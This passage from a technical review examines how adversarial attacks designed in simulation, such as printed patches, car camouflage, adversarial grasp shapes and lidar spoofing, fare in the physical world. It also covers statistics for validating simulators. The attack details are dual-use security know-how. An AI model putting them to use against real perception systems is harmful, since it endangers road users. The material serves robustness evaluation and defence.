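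AdvGrasp searches for changes to an object's shape that lower two scores. One measures how much weight the grasp supports for a given force, and the other measures how large a disturbance it can withstand. A penalty on rough surfaces keeps the shape plausible. AdvGrasp then tests the objects in PyBullet, a physics simulator.

Across 20 objects held by two fingers, the average minimum gripping force rose from 19.8 to 26.1 newtons. But six became easier to hold, including a toy aeroplane whose minimum force halved. The optimisation lowered scores calculated with a formula, while PyBullet simulated the contacts step by step, and the two methods evidently gave conflicting results for some shapes. The same mismatch arises when camouflage is designed in one renderer and tested in another.

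The attack worked well on a tomato soup can, raising the minimum force needed to grip it in PyBullet from 16.2 to 32.0 newtons. If the simulator is right, a gripper pressing with 20 newtons should lift the original and drop the altered version. The paper reports that real-world tests also supported the method. A fair physical comparison needs both shapes made from the same material, so that only the shape differs. It also needs several objects, including those for which the formula and the simulator disagreed.

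*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies the idea to robots that choose their own movements. The method deforms an object, tests a trained control program on it in simulation, and uses the result to search for a shape that the program handles less well. The tasks include lifting and shaking an object, inserting a part, and opening a drawer. The drawer task is scored by how far the drawer opens, so the search can distinguish a near success from a complete failure.

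Before each test, a program divides the deformed shape into convex pieces, which have no hollows. This makes the contact calculation more stable and avoids some 3D printing errors, but it can also remove fine detail. If the pieces fill in a narrow groove that would have made the grip fail, the simulator tests a different object from the one the search proposed.

### Small disturbances that make a walking robot fail

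For a walking robot, the order and timing of disturbances can matter more than their size. A push that is harmless while all four feet are on the ground may cause a fall when two are in the air, especially if an earlier push has tilted the body.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for sequences of small disturbances that would make learned controllers for four-legged robots fail. These controllers had appeared robust to sensor noise and outside disturbances, but even the best of them could fail badly under a carefully chosen sequence.

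Random testing can easily miss these failures. If a disturbance can push left or right at each of 50 moments, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and only a few may make the robot fall. An adversarial search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next sequence, so it can find a rare failure much sooner. The researchers describe their method as a first step towards quantitative verification, but a search that finds no failure leaves nearly all of those sequences untested.

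## Where simulation and reality differ

A series of small pushes that topples a simulated walking robot may leave the real robot standing if the simulator gives its feet too little grip. A camouflage pattern that hides a car in CARLA may fail on a real car because the printer dulled its colours. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens with the built object and a real sensor. Most of its sources correspond to a link in the formula y = f(c(r(T, s))):

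| Source | Link | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene content | s | The simulated street has no lorries | Vary the scenes or reconstruct the real one |
| Light and material | r | Coloured light darkens half the pattern | Improve the renderer or vary the lighting |
| Printing and paint | T | A bright green comes out dull | Penalise unprintable colours, calibrate the printer |
| Camera | c | Overexposure turns pale stripes white | Model exposure, noise and processing |
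| Response to synthetic images | f | The detector misses ordinary rendered cars | Make the images look more like photographs |
| Sensor assumptions | c | The test places fake lidar points exactly | Measure what real sensors allow |
| Dynamics | changes in s | The floor is too slippery | Tune the simulator to recorded movements |

### Scene content

*CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) follows NVIDIA in dividing the differences between simulation and reality into a content gap and an appearance gap. The content gap covers which objects appear, how often, where and at what size. The appearance gap covers differences between the pixels of simulated and real images, and it is the only one of the two that better graphics narrow.

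In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gap they measured between simulation and reality to scene content. They used images from CARLA to design a car camouflage against four detectors at once, then tested it at 20 CARLA locations not used in the design. They then covered a 1:18 model car in matte plastic film bearing the pattern. They counted an image as a success if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

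| Detectors | CARLA | Model car | Difference | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four used in the design | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 points | 14% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 points | 11% |
| Vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 points | 12% |

The paper describes the decline as approximately 10%. This is the average difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is slightly larger.

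The researchers attribute the decline mainly to CARLA's scenes, which did not reproduce the places where they photographed the model. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by building one of those places in CARLA or by photographing the model in several settings and comparing the results.

Differences in camera positions between the simulated and physical tests could also hide part of the gap. In CARLA, the camouflages that the team compared generally worked best from the front, the rear and above, and worst from the side at a low height. For example, an attack might succeed in 90% of simulated views from above and 60% from the side, and printing might lower both rates by 20 points. If a third of the simulated views are from above and the rest are from the side, the simulated average is 70%. If two thirds of the photographs are from above, the physical average is 60%.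 The measured gap is then 10 points, although the gap from each position is 20. The team reported only that the photographs covered various angles, distances and conditions.

A 1:18 model also leaves out many of the conditions that affect a full-size car. It is about 25 centimetres long, so a camera 1 metre away stands in for one at 18 metres, but with no haze or traffic in between. Matte film doesn't reflect the sky as lacquered doors and windows do. Covering a real car would take many printed sheets, with joins between them and gaps around the doors. The surroundings don't shrink with the car, and a detector may be less sure that a toy on a full-size surface is a car at all. The paper gives no overall miss rate for the model without camouflage, so the pattern may not account for all of the 65 to 73% miss rate.

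Researchers can narrow the content gap by testing in many scenes or by reconstructing the real location, as AdvScene does. More scenes help only if they contain the objects that matter, and a reconstruction represents only the location it was built from.

Some papers don't report enough to calculate the gap between simulation and reality. In digital images, the patch from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced mean average precision to 28% on one dataset, compared with 50 to 56% for plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches. For CARLA and for printed patches, however, the paper shows example pictures but no success rates.

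### Light, material and shape

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared printed patches with digital copies in the same indoor scene. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The main patch could be placed anywhere in the image and was designed to make the object detector YOLOv3 miss everything.

Changes in geometry had similar effects on the printed and digital patches, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Larger patches hid more objects. Both versions tolerated tilts of up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but stopped working when turned more than 20 degrees around the third.

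The effects of colour changes did not match between the real and digital tests. The team changed the colour of the real light with an adjustable bulb, then tried to reproduce each photograph by digitally recolouring a picture taken in normal light. In one example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene but 0.14 in the digital copy, so the digital test made the patch look much more effective than it was. The paper's largest reported discrepancy, 64%, comes from this example.

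A simple calculation shows why recolouring a picture doesn't reproduce coloured light. Suppose a red area of the patch reflects 0.8 of red light, 0.2 of green and 0.2 of blue. A bluish lamp supplies 0.2 of full red, 0.2 of full green and 1.0 of full blue. The camera receives the products:

(0.8 × 0.2, 0.2 × 0.2, 0.2 × 1.0) = (0.16, 0.04, 0.20).

The red area looks dark purple under the blue lamp. A digital hue shift from red to blue would instead make it bright blue (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). The lamp also turns white paper blue, while a hue shift leaves white unchanged.

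Schack and colleagues allowed for some of this by training a small neural network to choose the best brightness, contrast, hue and saturation for each copy. These four settings change the whole picture in the same way, so they can't darken the red parts and leave the blue parts bright. The team also trained the network on only 23 images and tested it on one. A better match might have reduced the discrepancy.

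The detector's performance fluctuated under digital hue changes but stayed steady under the real lamp, so the strange colours, rather than the patch, may have caused some of the missed objects in the digital copy. Testing the detector on the same recoloured scene without a patch would show how many.

A physically based renderer can correctly multiply the lamp's light by the surface's reflectance if it has accurate measurements of both. Using three numbers per colour is still a simplification. Two inks that look the same in daylight can look different under an LED, because the eye and the camera combine many wavelengths into three signals.

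#### Duct tape that did not face the camera

A surface also bends, which changes its outline and the light on it. Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* describes two failed attempts to use household materials to hide a person from a detector.

The first design used duct tape in seven colours. A program attached simulated two-inch squares to tracked points on the person's body, searched for the squares that affected the detector most, and added tape until the detector missed the person. The researcher then stuck about 70 real squares onto an outfit, but the design failed in test photographs.

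The researcher thinks the results differed because the simulated tape always faced the camera, while the real tape followed the curves of the body. The simulation also left out shadows, so tape on the shaded side had the wrong colours. Larger pieces of cardboard and face masks covered in tape were supposed to stay flat and face the camera, but they were hard to keep in position. The researcher again blames the angles and the lighting.

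Both explanations are plausible and describe the usual faults of a flat overlay, but the researcher did not correct one fault at a time to see which mattered. Rendering the tape on a curved body, first without shadows and then with them, would have shown whether the simulation could have predicted the failure.

A 3D model of the wearer can represent curves and folds, but only in the simulated poses. Real cloth moves with each step, and tape stiffens the cloth beneath it.

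### Printing and paint

Screens can show colours that ink cannot. A saturated green in the image file may print as a duller green, and the detector may respond differently to it. The six-image printout test showed that printing alone can remove much of an attack's effect.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, credits the non-printability score, the usual penalty on such colours, to Sharif and colleagues and gives this version:

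L = Σ_{c ∈ p} min_{k ∈ C} ‖c − k‖²

Here p is the patch, c is the colour of one of its pixels, and C is a list of colours that the printer can produce. For each pixel, the program finds the nearest colour on the list and adds the squared distance to the score. Suppose the greys on the list run from 0.3 to 0.7. A pixel with a grey value of 0.7 adds nothing, while one of 0.8 differs from the nearest printable grey by 0.1 in each of red, green and blue, so it adds 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.

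The score shows whether a printer can produce a colour, but not which colour it will produce for a given value in the file. If this printer compresses greys towards the middle, it may print 0.7 as 0.63 and 0.3 as 0.37. A pattern made from these two greys has a score of zero, yet printing reduces its contrast from 0.40 to 0.26. The score is also only one term in the optimisation, so if its weight is low, the final pattern may contain some unprintable colours that make the attack stronger.

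Colour calibration directly models how printing and photography change digital colours. For *TRAP* (2026), which presents patch attacks on robots that follow written instructions, the researchers print a board of reference colours, photograph it in real conditions and train a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the digital one. During optimisation, the network converts the patch's colours before another step puts the patch into perspective, so the program designs the pattern using the colours that the camera is likely to record.

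The network learns the combined effect of the printer, the paper, the room's light and the camera. This makes calibration simple, but the mapping goes out of date when the lamp or phone changes. The mapping also can't recover colours outside the printer's range. A tester could photograph the same board in several kinds of light and use the spread of results to set a realistic range of colour errors.

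#### Random errors and systematic ones

Another approach is to test whether a patch tolerates colour errors. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulates printing by randomly changing the patch's values by up to a set percentage. The experiment compares an ordinary patch with patches whose brightness the designers had restricted to make them less conspicuous. The attack success rates were:

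| Colour drift | Ordinary patch | Brightness limit 0.35 | Brightness limit 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Up to 10% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| Up to 15% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| Up to 20% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 27.3% |

The ordinary patch and the patch with a limit of 0.35 worked equally well as digital files, but a 20% drift lowered the success rate of one by 6 points and the other by 22. A digital success rate therefore doesn't measure how much error a pattern can tolerate.

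The experiment is less informative about real printers. When the patch is far away, each camera pixel averages several patch pixels, so random errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel. If a printer makes every green too dark, averaging doesn't remove the error. The test would be more realistic if it shifted all similar colours together, by amounts taken from a printed colour chart.

#### Using the measured range of an ink

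*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tests patterns against models that process images of vehicles taken from almost directly overhead, and restricts the patterns to the measured colour range of real inks. This restriction strengthened the attack in some tests of image segmentation, which labels every pixel, although a smaller choice of colours would be expected to weaken it. The improvement exceeded the normal variation between runs for three of six models with a fixed list of classes.

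The suggested explanation is that printable colours are less saturated and tend to produce coarser patterns, which leads the program to produce structure that is more likely to survive. If this is right, ignoring the printer's limits can result in a worse pattern even in simulation.

The study also compared its simulation with a printed pattern on a diecast model car indoors. The simulated success rate was 0.121, and the physical data gave an upper bound of 0.133. The physical data are consistent with the simulated rate, but also with a rate close to zero. No successes in 21 independent trials would also give a 95% upper bound of 0.133. The study concludes that its physical sample is too small to detect a gap between the simulated and physical rates. A larger sample could detect one, but would not show whether the renderer, the ink or the indoor model car caused it.

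### Camera exposure, noise and processing

A camera cannot record light beyond a maximum value. Suppose a patch has stripes with brightness 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale where the camera's maximum is 1. If the light triples and the exposure stays the same, their brightness rises to 2.4 and 1.2, but the camera records both as 1, so the pattern disappears from the image.

Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room's brightness from 4 to 61 lux. Once parts of the picture reached their maximum brightness value, the detector did as well with the printed patch as without one. Dimmer light had little effect on how well the patch worked. The digital patch worked about equally well over the whole range, so the digital test did not reveal this failure.

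Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which prevents some overexposure and underexposure, but not all, because each picture has a single exposure. For example, a camera in a dark tunnel may overexpose a sign in the sunlight outside. In dim scenes, automatic exposure brightens the picture but also makes it noisier.

The team also altered pictures digitally to imitate a poor camera or printer. Strong blurring removed the patch's effect, because the patch depends on some fine detail. Reducing the number of colours weakened it much less, which suggests that a printer's limited palette matters less than inaccurate colours.

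A simulator can include a camera model that limits brightness, adds noise and applies the same sharpening and compression as the real device. The settings have to come from that device, but a phone may brighten shadows and sharpen edges in ways that its maker doesn't publish. An easy way to check the camera model is to photograph a chart of grey steps and fine stripes, render the same chart, and compare which steps and stripes remain visible.

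### How the model responds to synthetic images

The victim model f is the same program in both worlds, but it may perform worse on rendered images. Pasios and Nikolaidis measured this with semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They trained the model on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from Germany, and tested it on photographs and on two CARLA towns. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer divided by their combined area:

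| Test images | Town10HD | Town01 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 28.22 | 34.69 |
| CARLA after image translation | 34.55 | 43.99 |
| Real photographs (Cityscapes) | 51.50 | 51.50 |

The model was much less accurate in CARLA even without an attack. A pattern might push an already uncertain model into an error that it would not make on a real street. Simulation could also understate the effect of an attack if a rendered car is so clean and isolated that the detector finds it easily.

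The model did worse in Town10HD than in Town01, even though Town10HD is newer and more detailed and is closer to the real photographs in five of the paper's six comparisons of image features. Models trained in CARLA also did worse in Town10HD, so its busier content may be the reason.

Some researchers train the victim model on synthetic images, which makes it accurate in the simulator. But this model differs from the one in a real car and may have different weaknesses. In *Fake it till you break it*, Zarei, Ward and colleagues (2023) examined whether attacks on models trained on synthetic images also work on models trained on real ones. They used a tool built on Unreal Engine to create images of pedestrians and vehicles, trained detectors on these images, and optimised patches against those detectors. They then applied the patches to real images and tested them on detectors trained on real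 data.

This experiment changes the images and the model together. If a patch works on both simulated and real images, it probably exploits features that both sets of detectors use. If it works on only one, either change could be responsible. Testing each set of detectors on both kinds of image would separate the effects of the two changes. Applying a patch to an existing image also leaves out printing and the camera's view of the printed surface, so the experiment addresses only part of the sim-to-real gap.

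#### Does image translation keep the pattern?

CARLA2Real tries to narrow the appearance gap by translating CARLA images into the style of real photographs. Along with each image, it uses the engine's data on depth, materials and surface directions, which helps it avoid mistakes such as drawing trees in the sky. It processes about 13 images a second on a powerful graphics card.

In the segmentation test, translation closed 27% of the difference between CARLA and real photographs in Town10HD, and 55% in Town01. The benefit varied greatly between objects. When Pasios and Nikolaidis trained a model on Town10HD images and tested it on real photographs, translation raised the IoU for roads from 27.77 to 84.94. For traffic signs, one of the objects that patch attacks target most often, it raised the IoU only from 1.99 to 2.38, while a model trained on real photographs scored 25.02.

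For adversarial testing, the translator also has to preserve the adversarial pattern, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Its training penalises large changes to the structure of the picture, but also rewards resemblance to the real dataset, which contains ordinary cars. The translator makes materials glossier and smooths jagged edges, and the vehicles that camouflage covers are among the objects it changes most. It could tone down an unusual pattern or, because it is also a neural network, respond to it unpredictably.

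Pasios and Nikolaidis developed their tool, which translates CARLA images into more realistic ones, for driving research, and their experiments don't include adversarial patterns. Suppose a camouflage hides a car from a detector in 80% of CARLA images but only 30% of translated ones. The success rates alone don't show whether the attack depended on CARLA's artificial look or the translator altered the camouflage.

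A tester could put a chart of known colours and stripe widths on the rendered car, translate the image, and compare the result with a photograph of the printed chart in similar light. If the translator changes the chart in ways that the camera does not, it will probably change the adversarial pattern too. Translating only the background would protect the pattern but bring back the lighting mismatch between the car and its surroundings.

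### Sensor assumptions

A simulated attack can also assume more control over a sensor than any real attacker has. The clearest example is lidar spoofing, in which an attacker shines a laser at the sensor. Researchers often test this in software much as they test printed patterns, though it is a different kind of attack.

Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse. If the reflection returns after time t, the object is at a distance of

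d = ct / 2,

where c here is the speed of light. An attacker can send back a false pulse. If it arrives 10 nanoseconds later than the true reflection would, the false point appears 1.5 metres further away. To place a point precisely, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire, so the attacking device detects the lidar's pulses and synchronises with them.

Earlier studies generally assumed that an attacker could place about 200 false points in any pattern chosen in advance. They used this assumption to test whether an object detector would report a car that wasn't there. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that no one had demonstrated such precise control, and that the studies relied on a single lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. They built a better spoofing device and tested nine lidars:

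| Earlier assumption | Finding |
|---|---|
| An attacker can place points in a chosen pattern | Feasible only on the VLP-16 |
| A fake object close in front of the car requires a weakness in the detector | Not required, because the improved device can inject more than 6,000 points |
| Synchronised pulses can remove a real object | Does not work on the newer lidars |
| Newer security features largely prevent spoofing | An unsynchronised attack can still remove objects |

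Newer lidars disrupt an attacker's chosen pattern of false points partly by varying the time between pulses. If the firing time varies unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 15 metres from its intended position. A software test that adds a neat, car-shaped group of points to the data omits this scatter and so exaggerates the threat.

An attacker can hide an object from a lidar without timing pulses precisely. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at a high frequency without synchronising them. The false returns displaced more than 5,000 genuine points in an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough, they say, to remove five cars. Some lidars give their pulses a recognisable signature, which can stop the basic version of the attack, but researchers have since adapted it by timing it to the lidar's scan.

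The old assumption therefore overestimated how easily attackers can create a fake car, and people also overestimated how well newer features defend against attacks. Sato and colleagues used their measurements to build more realistic models of both kinds of attack, including the errors in where the points land. They then used these models to test three types of detector trained on five datasets. This is the right remedy, but it covers only the lidars that someone has measured and needs repeating when manufacturers change their designs.

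The simulator also has to reproduce the signal that a defence uses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that high-frequency pulses turn the list of points into almost random noise, from which no program could recover the scene. The proposed defence therefore uses the full waveform, the record of returning light from which the lidar calculates its points, so a simulator that outputs only points can't test it.

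### Dynamics

When the model's output moves a vehicle or a robot, errors in simulated friction, mass or motor response change what happens next. Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, measured such errors for a robot arm and tried to remove them. They used motion-capture recordings of the real arm in ten tasks. Two involved only movement, and in the other eight the arm pushed or rolled wooden and plastic objects.

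The team simulated the same tasks in five physics engines, counting three versions of one engine separately. For each task, a search program adjusted 31 settings to bring the simulation closer to the recording. The error was the average distance between the real and simulated wrist, plus the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions. For three of the experiments, the lowest errors in any engine, apparently in metres, were:

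| Experiment | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2, arm movement only | 0.115 | 0.098 | 14% |
| Task 6, rolling object | 0.597 | 0.055 | 91% |
| All ten tasks together | 2.301 | 1.736 | 25% |

The other eight tasks fell between 14% and 91%. The most influential settings were the time step, object friction and maximum joint speed.

No engine was best at every task. Newton did best when the arm moved without touching anything, and PyBullet, which AdvGrasp also used, did best in three of the rolling tasks. With its standard settings, PyBullet had an error of about 500 in two of these tasks, presumably because the object kept rolling, but after tuning it had the lowest error of any engine in both. Checking a simulator's settings on the task at hand is therefore more reliable than trusting its reputation.

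The large improvements came from tuning each task separately. A single set of settings for all ten tasks reduced their summed error by only a quarter. This may be partly because the search was harder, but settings that suit a rolling cylinder may also be wrong for a sliding cube.

Adjusting more settings didn't reliably help. With 57 settings instead of 31, the best result was worse in five of the eleven experiments. The larger set included all the original settings, so the program must have missed better combinations. Its average result improved, however, in 35 of the 55 pairings of engine and experiment.

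Collins and colleagues tuned and scored the simulators on the same recordings, so these figures measure how well a simulator can fit known movements, not how well it predicts new ones. Two wrong settings can also cancel out. Suppose a real object starts at 1 metre per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and slides about 10 centimetres. A simulator set to 1.2 metres per second and a coefficient of 0.72 gives the same distance. It fits the recording, but if it uses the same coefficient when a gripper picks up the object, it overestimates the gripper's hold by 44%.

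This is a particular problem for adversarial tests, because the search targets unusual shapes and pushes that may be far from the recorded movements. Before trusting a simulated failure, a researcher should hold back some recordings, tune the simulator on the rest, and check its predictions on tasks close to the failure.

### Randomised conditions

If the true friction, lighting or colour error is unknown, a researcher can sample many values instead of choosing one. Expectation over transformation does this to design adversarial patterns, and domain randomisation does it to train robot controllers.

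Randomising a simulation helps only if it includes the changes that a patch will undergo in reality. Random hue shifts would prepare it for turning bright blue, but not for turning dark purple under a blue lamp. Independent colour noise doesn't prepare it for a printer that darkens every green. Taking more samples of the same hue shifts or noise doesn't fix either problem.

Collins and colleagues note that researchers usually choose the range of simulated conditions by hand, and that it may not match the conditions in which the robot will work. They advise against varying friction and joint speed too widely when accurate measurements are available. In an attack, too wide a range makes the program optimize the pattern partly for conditions that may never occur, which can make the pattern weaker in the ones that do.

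In a simulated test of a finished pattern, the range of conditions sampled can determine the result. Suppose a patch delays a car's braking, and the car overshoots a stop line only if the road's friction coefficient is below 0.5. If the tester samples values evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the car overshoots in 25% of runs. If the tester samples from 0.2 to 0.8, it overshoots in 50%, although the patch, the car and the detector are the same. Reporting the 0.5 threshold would let readers apply the result to the roads they care about.

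## What a simulated result allows one to conclude

Suppose a camouflage pattern hides a car from a detector in 80% of the images rendered in CARLA. To conclude that a real car painted with the pattern would also go undetected, a researcher has to accept four premises:

1. Someone can make the rendered pattern with real ink or paint.
2. The tested conditions resemble those that the real object will meet.
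3. The victim model responds to renders as it does to photographs.
4. The score counts a failure that matters.

If the four premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any premise is false, the simulated success is no longer a good reason to expect success on a real car, though the attack could still work there.

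### Testing the four premises

Printing is the main threat to the first premise. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect. On average, printing changed the colour of 99.34% of a patch's pixels, although that figure probably includes many tiny changes. A researcher can check this premise without painting a car by printing a sample of the pattern, measuring its colours against a reference chart, and repeating the simulation with the measured colours. If the success rate stays near 80%, the printer's colours are not a serious problem.

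The second premise can fail because of a difference nobody thought to record. In the vase experiment by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, the position of the patch mattered as much as the light. With their best patch 10 inches directly in front of the vase, under an LED bulb, the detector found the vase in 27 of 500 frames. With the patch slightly to the right, it found the vase in all 500. At 15 inches, it found the vase in no frames with the patch directly in front and in 479 with the patch slightly to the right. To support this premise, a researcher needs a record of the real conditions, such as camera positions and light levels from actual drives past the site, and simulated results for each.

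Researchers sometimes give up the third premise to get a working test. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 on CARLA data before attacking them, because the public versions did poorly on CARLA images. The results therefore apply only to the retrained detectors. The best evidence for the premise comes from running one unchanged model on matching photographs and renders of the same object, both with and without the pattern. Testing only the plain object isn't enough, because a detector could handle ordinary paint equally well in photographs and renders and still respond differently to an unusual pattern.

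How much a measured failure matters depends on the system under attack. *CAAP* (2026), which attacks palmprint recognition, reports physical tests on ten people, with 20 photographs of each person's hand for each type of attack. It counts an attack on a person as successful if at least one photograph fooled the model. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, this rule would count the attack as successful on 88% of people. The rule suits a lock that allows 20 attempts, but a driving system can usually ignore one bad frame, so the relevant evidence for a car comes from a closed-loop test.

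### Why a failed attack doesn't show safety

A successful attack in simulation shows that at least one pattern fools the model under at least one set of simulated conditions. Even if some of the simulation's assumptions are doubtful, the defender has a specific pattern to print and a specific situation to check. A failed attack shows only that one pattern didn't work in the rendered conditions. A different pattern or camera angle might have worked.

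Running more tests helps with only part of this problem. If a fixed pattern fails in all of n conditions drawn independently at random, the 95% upper bound on its success rate in such conditions is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 renders. This bound applies only to that pattern in the simulator under randomly drawn conditions, whereas an attacker can choose both the pattern and the place. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) says that autonomous vehicle testing in general still lacks good answers on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and how errors in a simulation affect a safety claim.

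When an attack fails, a researcher should at least try a stronger one. Hingun and colleagues did this after their retrained detectors resisted most patches. Their standard attack used one patch for every sign of the same type, so they also designed a separate patch for each individual sign:

| Retrained detector | One patch per type of sign | One patch per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% |
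| YOLOF | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The researchers describe the second set of success rates as upper bounds, but a better optimisation method could find stronger patches, so the rates are upper bounds only for attacks no better than the one they used. They do say that their conclusion is tentative and needs further research.

Driving tests offer some evidence on how well individual results carry over. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital copy of part of a California test track. They simulated an autonomous car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road, and varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far they got and how long they paused. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. There, the cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of eight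 runs, including one collision, while those that were safe in simulation were safe in 93.3% of runs.

Each safe result concerned one specific crossing, which the team then repeated, so these results don't show that safe simulations are generally more reliable than unsafe ones. Nor did a safe result show that the car could handle every hesitant pedestrian, since the same search had found crossings that the car couldn't handle.

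### Optimisation can exploit the simulator's errors

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) describes a case from robot navigation. In the simulator Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Training rewarded short routes, and the simulated robots learned to cut corners by sliding, sometimes along paths that appeared to pass through walls. A real robot stops when its bumper touches something, so these shortcuts failed completely outside the simulator.

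An adversarial pattern can exploit errors in a renderer. The optimisation program keeps any change that lowers the detector's confidence, whether the change works because of a real weakness in the detector or because the renderer left out a reflection. Such errors are common. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) notes that differentiable renderers use approximations and that their images are still far from resembling real objects.

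Choosing the best pattern creates a gap even if the renderer is right on average. Suppose the true success rates of a set of patterns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The renderer adds an independent error to each rate, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A researcher tests the patterns in simulation and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the results are:

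| Patterns tested | Simulated rate of the winner | True rate of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 10 | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 23 points |

The search finds better patterns, since the true rate rises from 40% to 63%. But the simulated rate rises twice as fast, because the selected pattern tends to be one whose success rate the renderer overestimates. Gradient-based optimisation may lead to a larger overestimate than in this example, since it moves the pattern towards the renderer's errors instead of choosing from a fixed list.

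A simulator that gives accurate results for ordinary paint or random textures may still be wrong about optimised patterns, so researchers need to validate it on both. They should also run the final test in a second renderer that was not used in the design. This can expose a large gap between the two renderers' results, as it did when Meloni and colleagues moved their textures to Unity. If both renderers share an error, such as leaving out reflections from lacquered paint, only a test with the built object can expose it.

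### Matching real and simulated trials

Researchers can validate a simulator by matching each photograph of the built object with a render of the same view, as Yuan and Zhang did. Kadian and colleagues did the equivalent for robots. They scanned a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and tested nine navigation models on five routes per arrangement, running each route three times in both the real room and the simulated copy. This gave 405 runs in each, and the real ones took about 40 hours.

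Matched pairs show whether the simulation is right about individual trials as well as on average. Suppose an attack succeeds in 14 of 20 photographs, and two simulators each give 16 successes in the matching renders:

| Result | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 14 | 10 |
| Succeeds only in the render | 2 | 6 |
| Succeeds only in the photograph | 0 | 4 |
| Fails in both | 4 | 0 |
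| Pairs that agree | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The attack succeeds in 80% of trials in both simulators and in 70% of the photographed trials, so the simulators look equally accurate if only averages are compared. But A correctly predicts the outcome of 90% of the trials, while B does so for only 50%. Two unrelated sets of results with these success rates would agree 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so B's renders don't help predict when the attack works.

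*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) suggests also checking whether a robot's performance falls under the same kinds of change in a simulator as in reality. For camouflage, this would mean comparing simulated and real results separately for rain, low light and distance. A simulator is misleading if the pattern fails there at long range but not in rain, while the real pattern fails in rain but not at long range.

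### Comparing the order of several attacks

Researchers often want to know which of several attacks is strongest, and for that the simulated success rates don't have to be accurate. Kadian and colleagues argue that the most important property of a simulator is whether a method that does better in simulation also does better in reality. They measure this with the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores:

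SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

In the original formula, sᵢ and rᵢ are the scores of navigation model i in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models. To apply it to adversarial examples, one would replace the models with attacks and the scores with attack success rates. A value of 1 means that the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores have little or no linear relation to the real ones.

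With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the SRCC for success rates was only 0.18. Almost every model succeeded nearly all the time in Habitat, while their real success rates varied widely. When the team turned off sliding, the SRCC rose to 0.844, the best result from a search over 22 combinations of settings. The team scored the search on the same nine models and room, so the correlation might be lower for new models.

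Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right but not in a straight line, and it can change a lot because of random noise if the real scores are close together. Rank correlation fixes the first problem but treats all errors of order alike, whether the real difference is one point or 30. Li and colleagues therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

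MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

V(i, j) is the real difference |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts methods i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages each method's largest V over all N methods. A lower value is better, and 0 means the simulator puts every pair in the right order.

Here is an example with four attacks and two new simulators:

| | Real | Simulator C | Simulator D |
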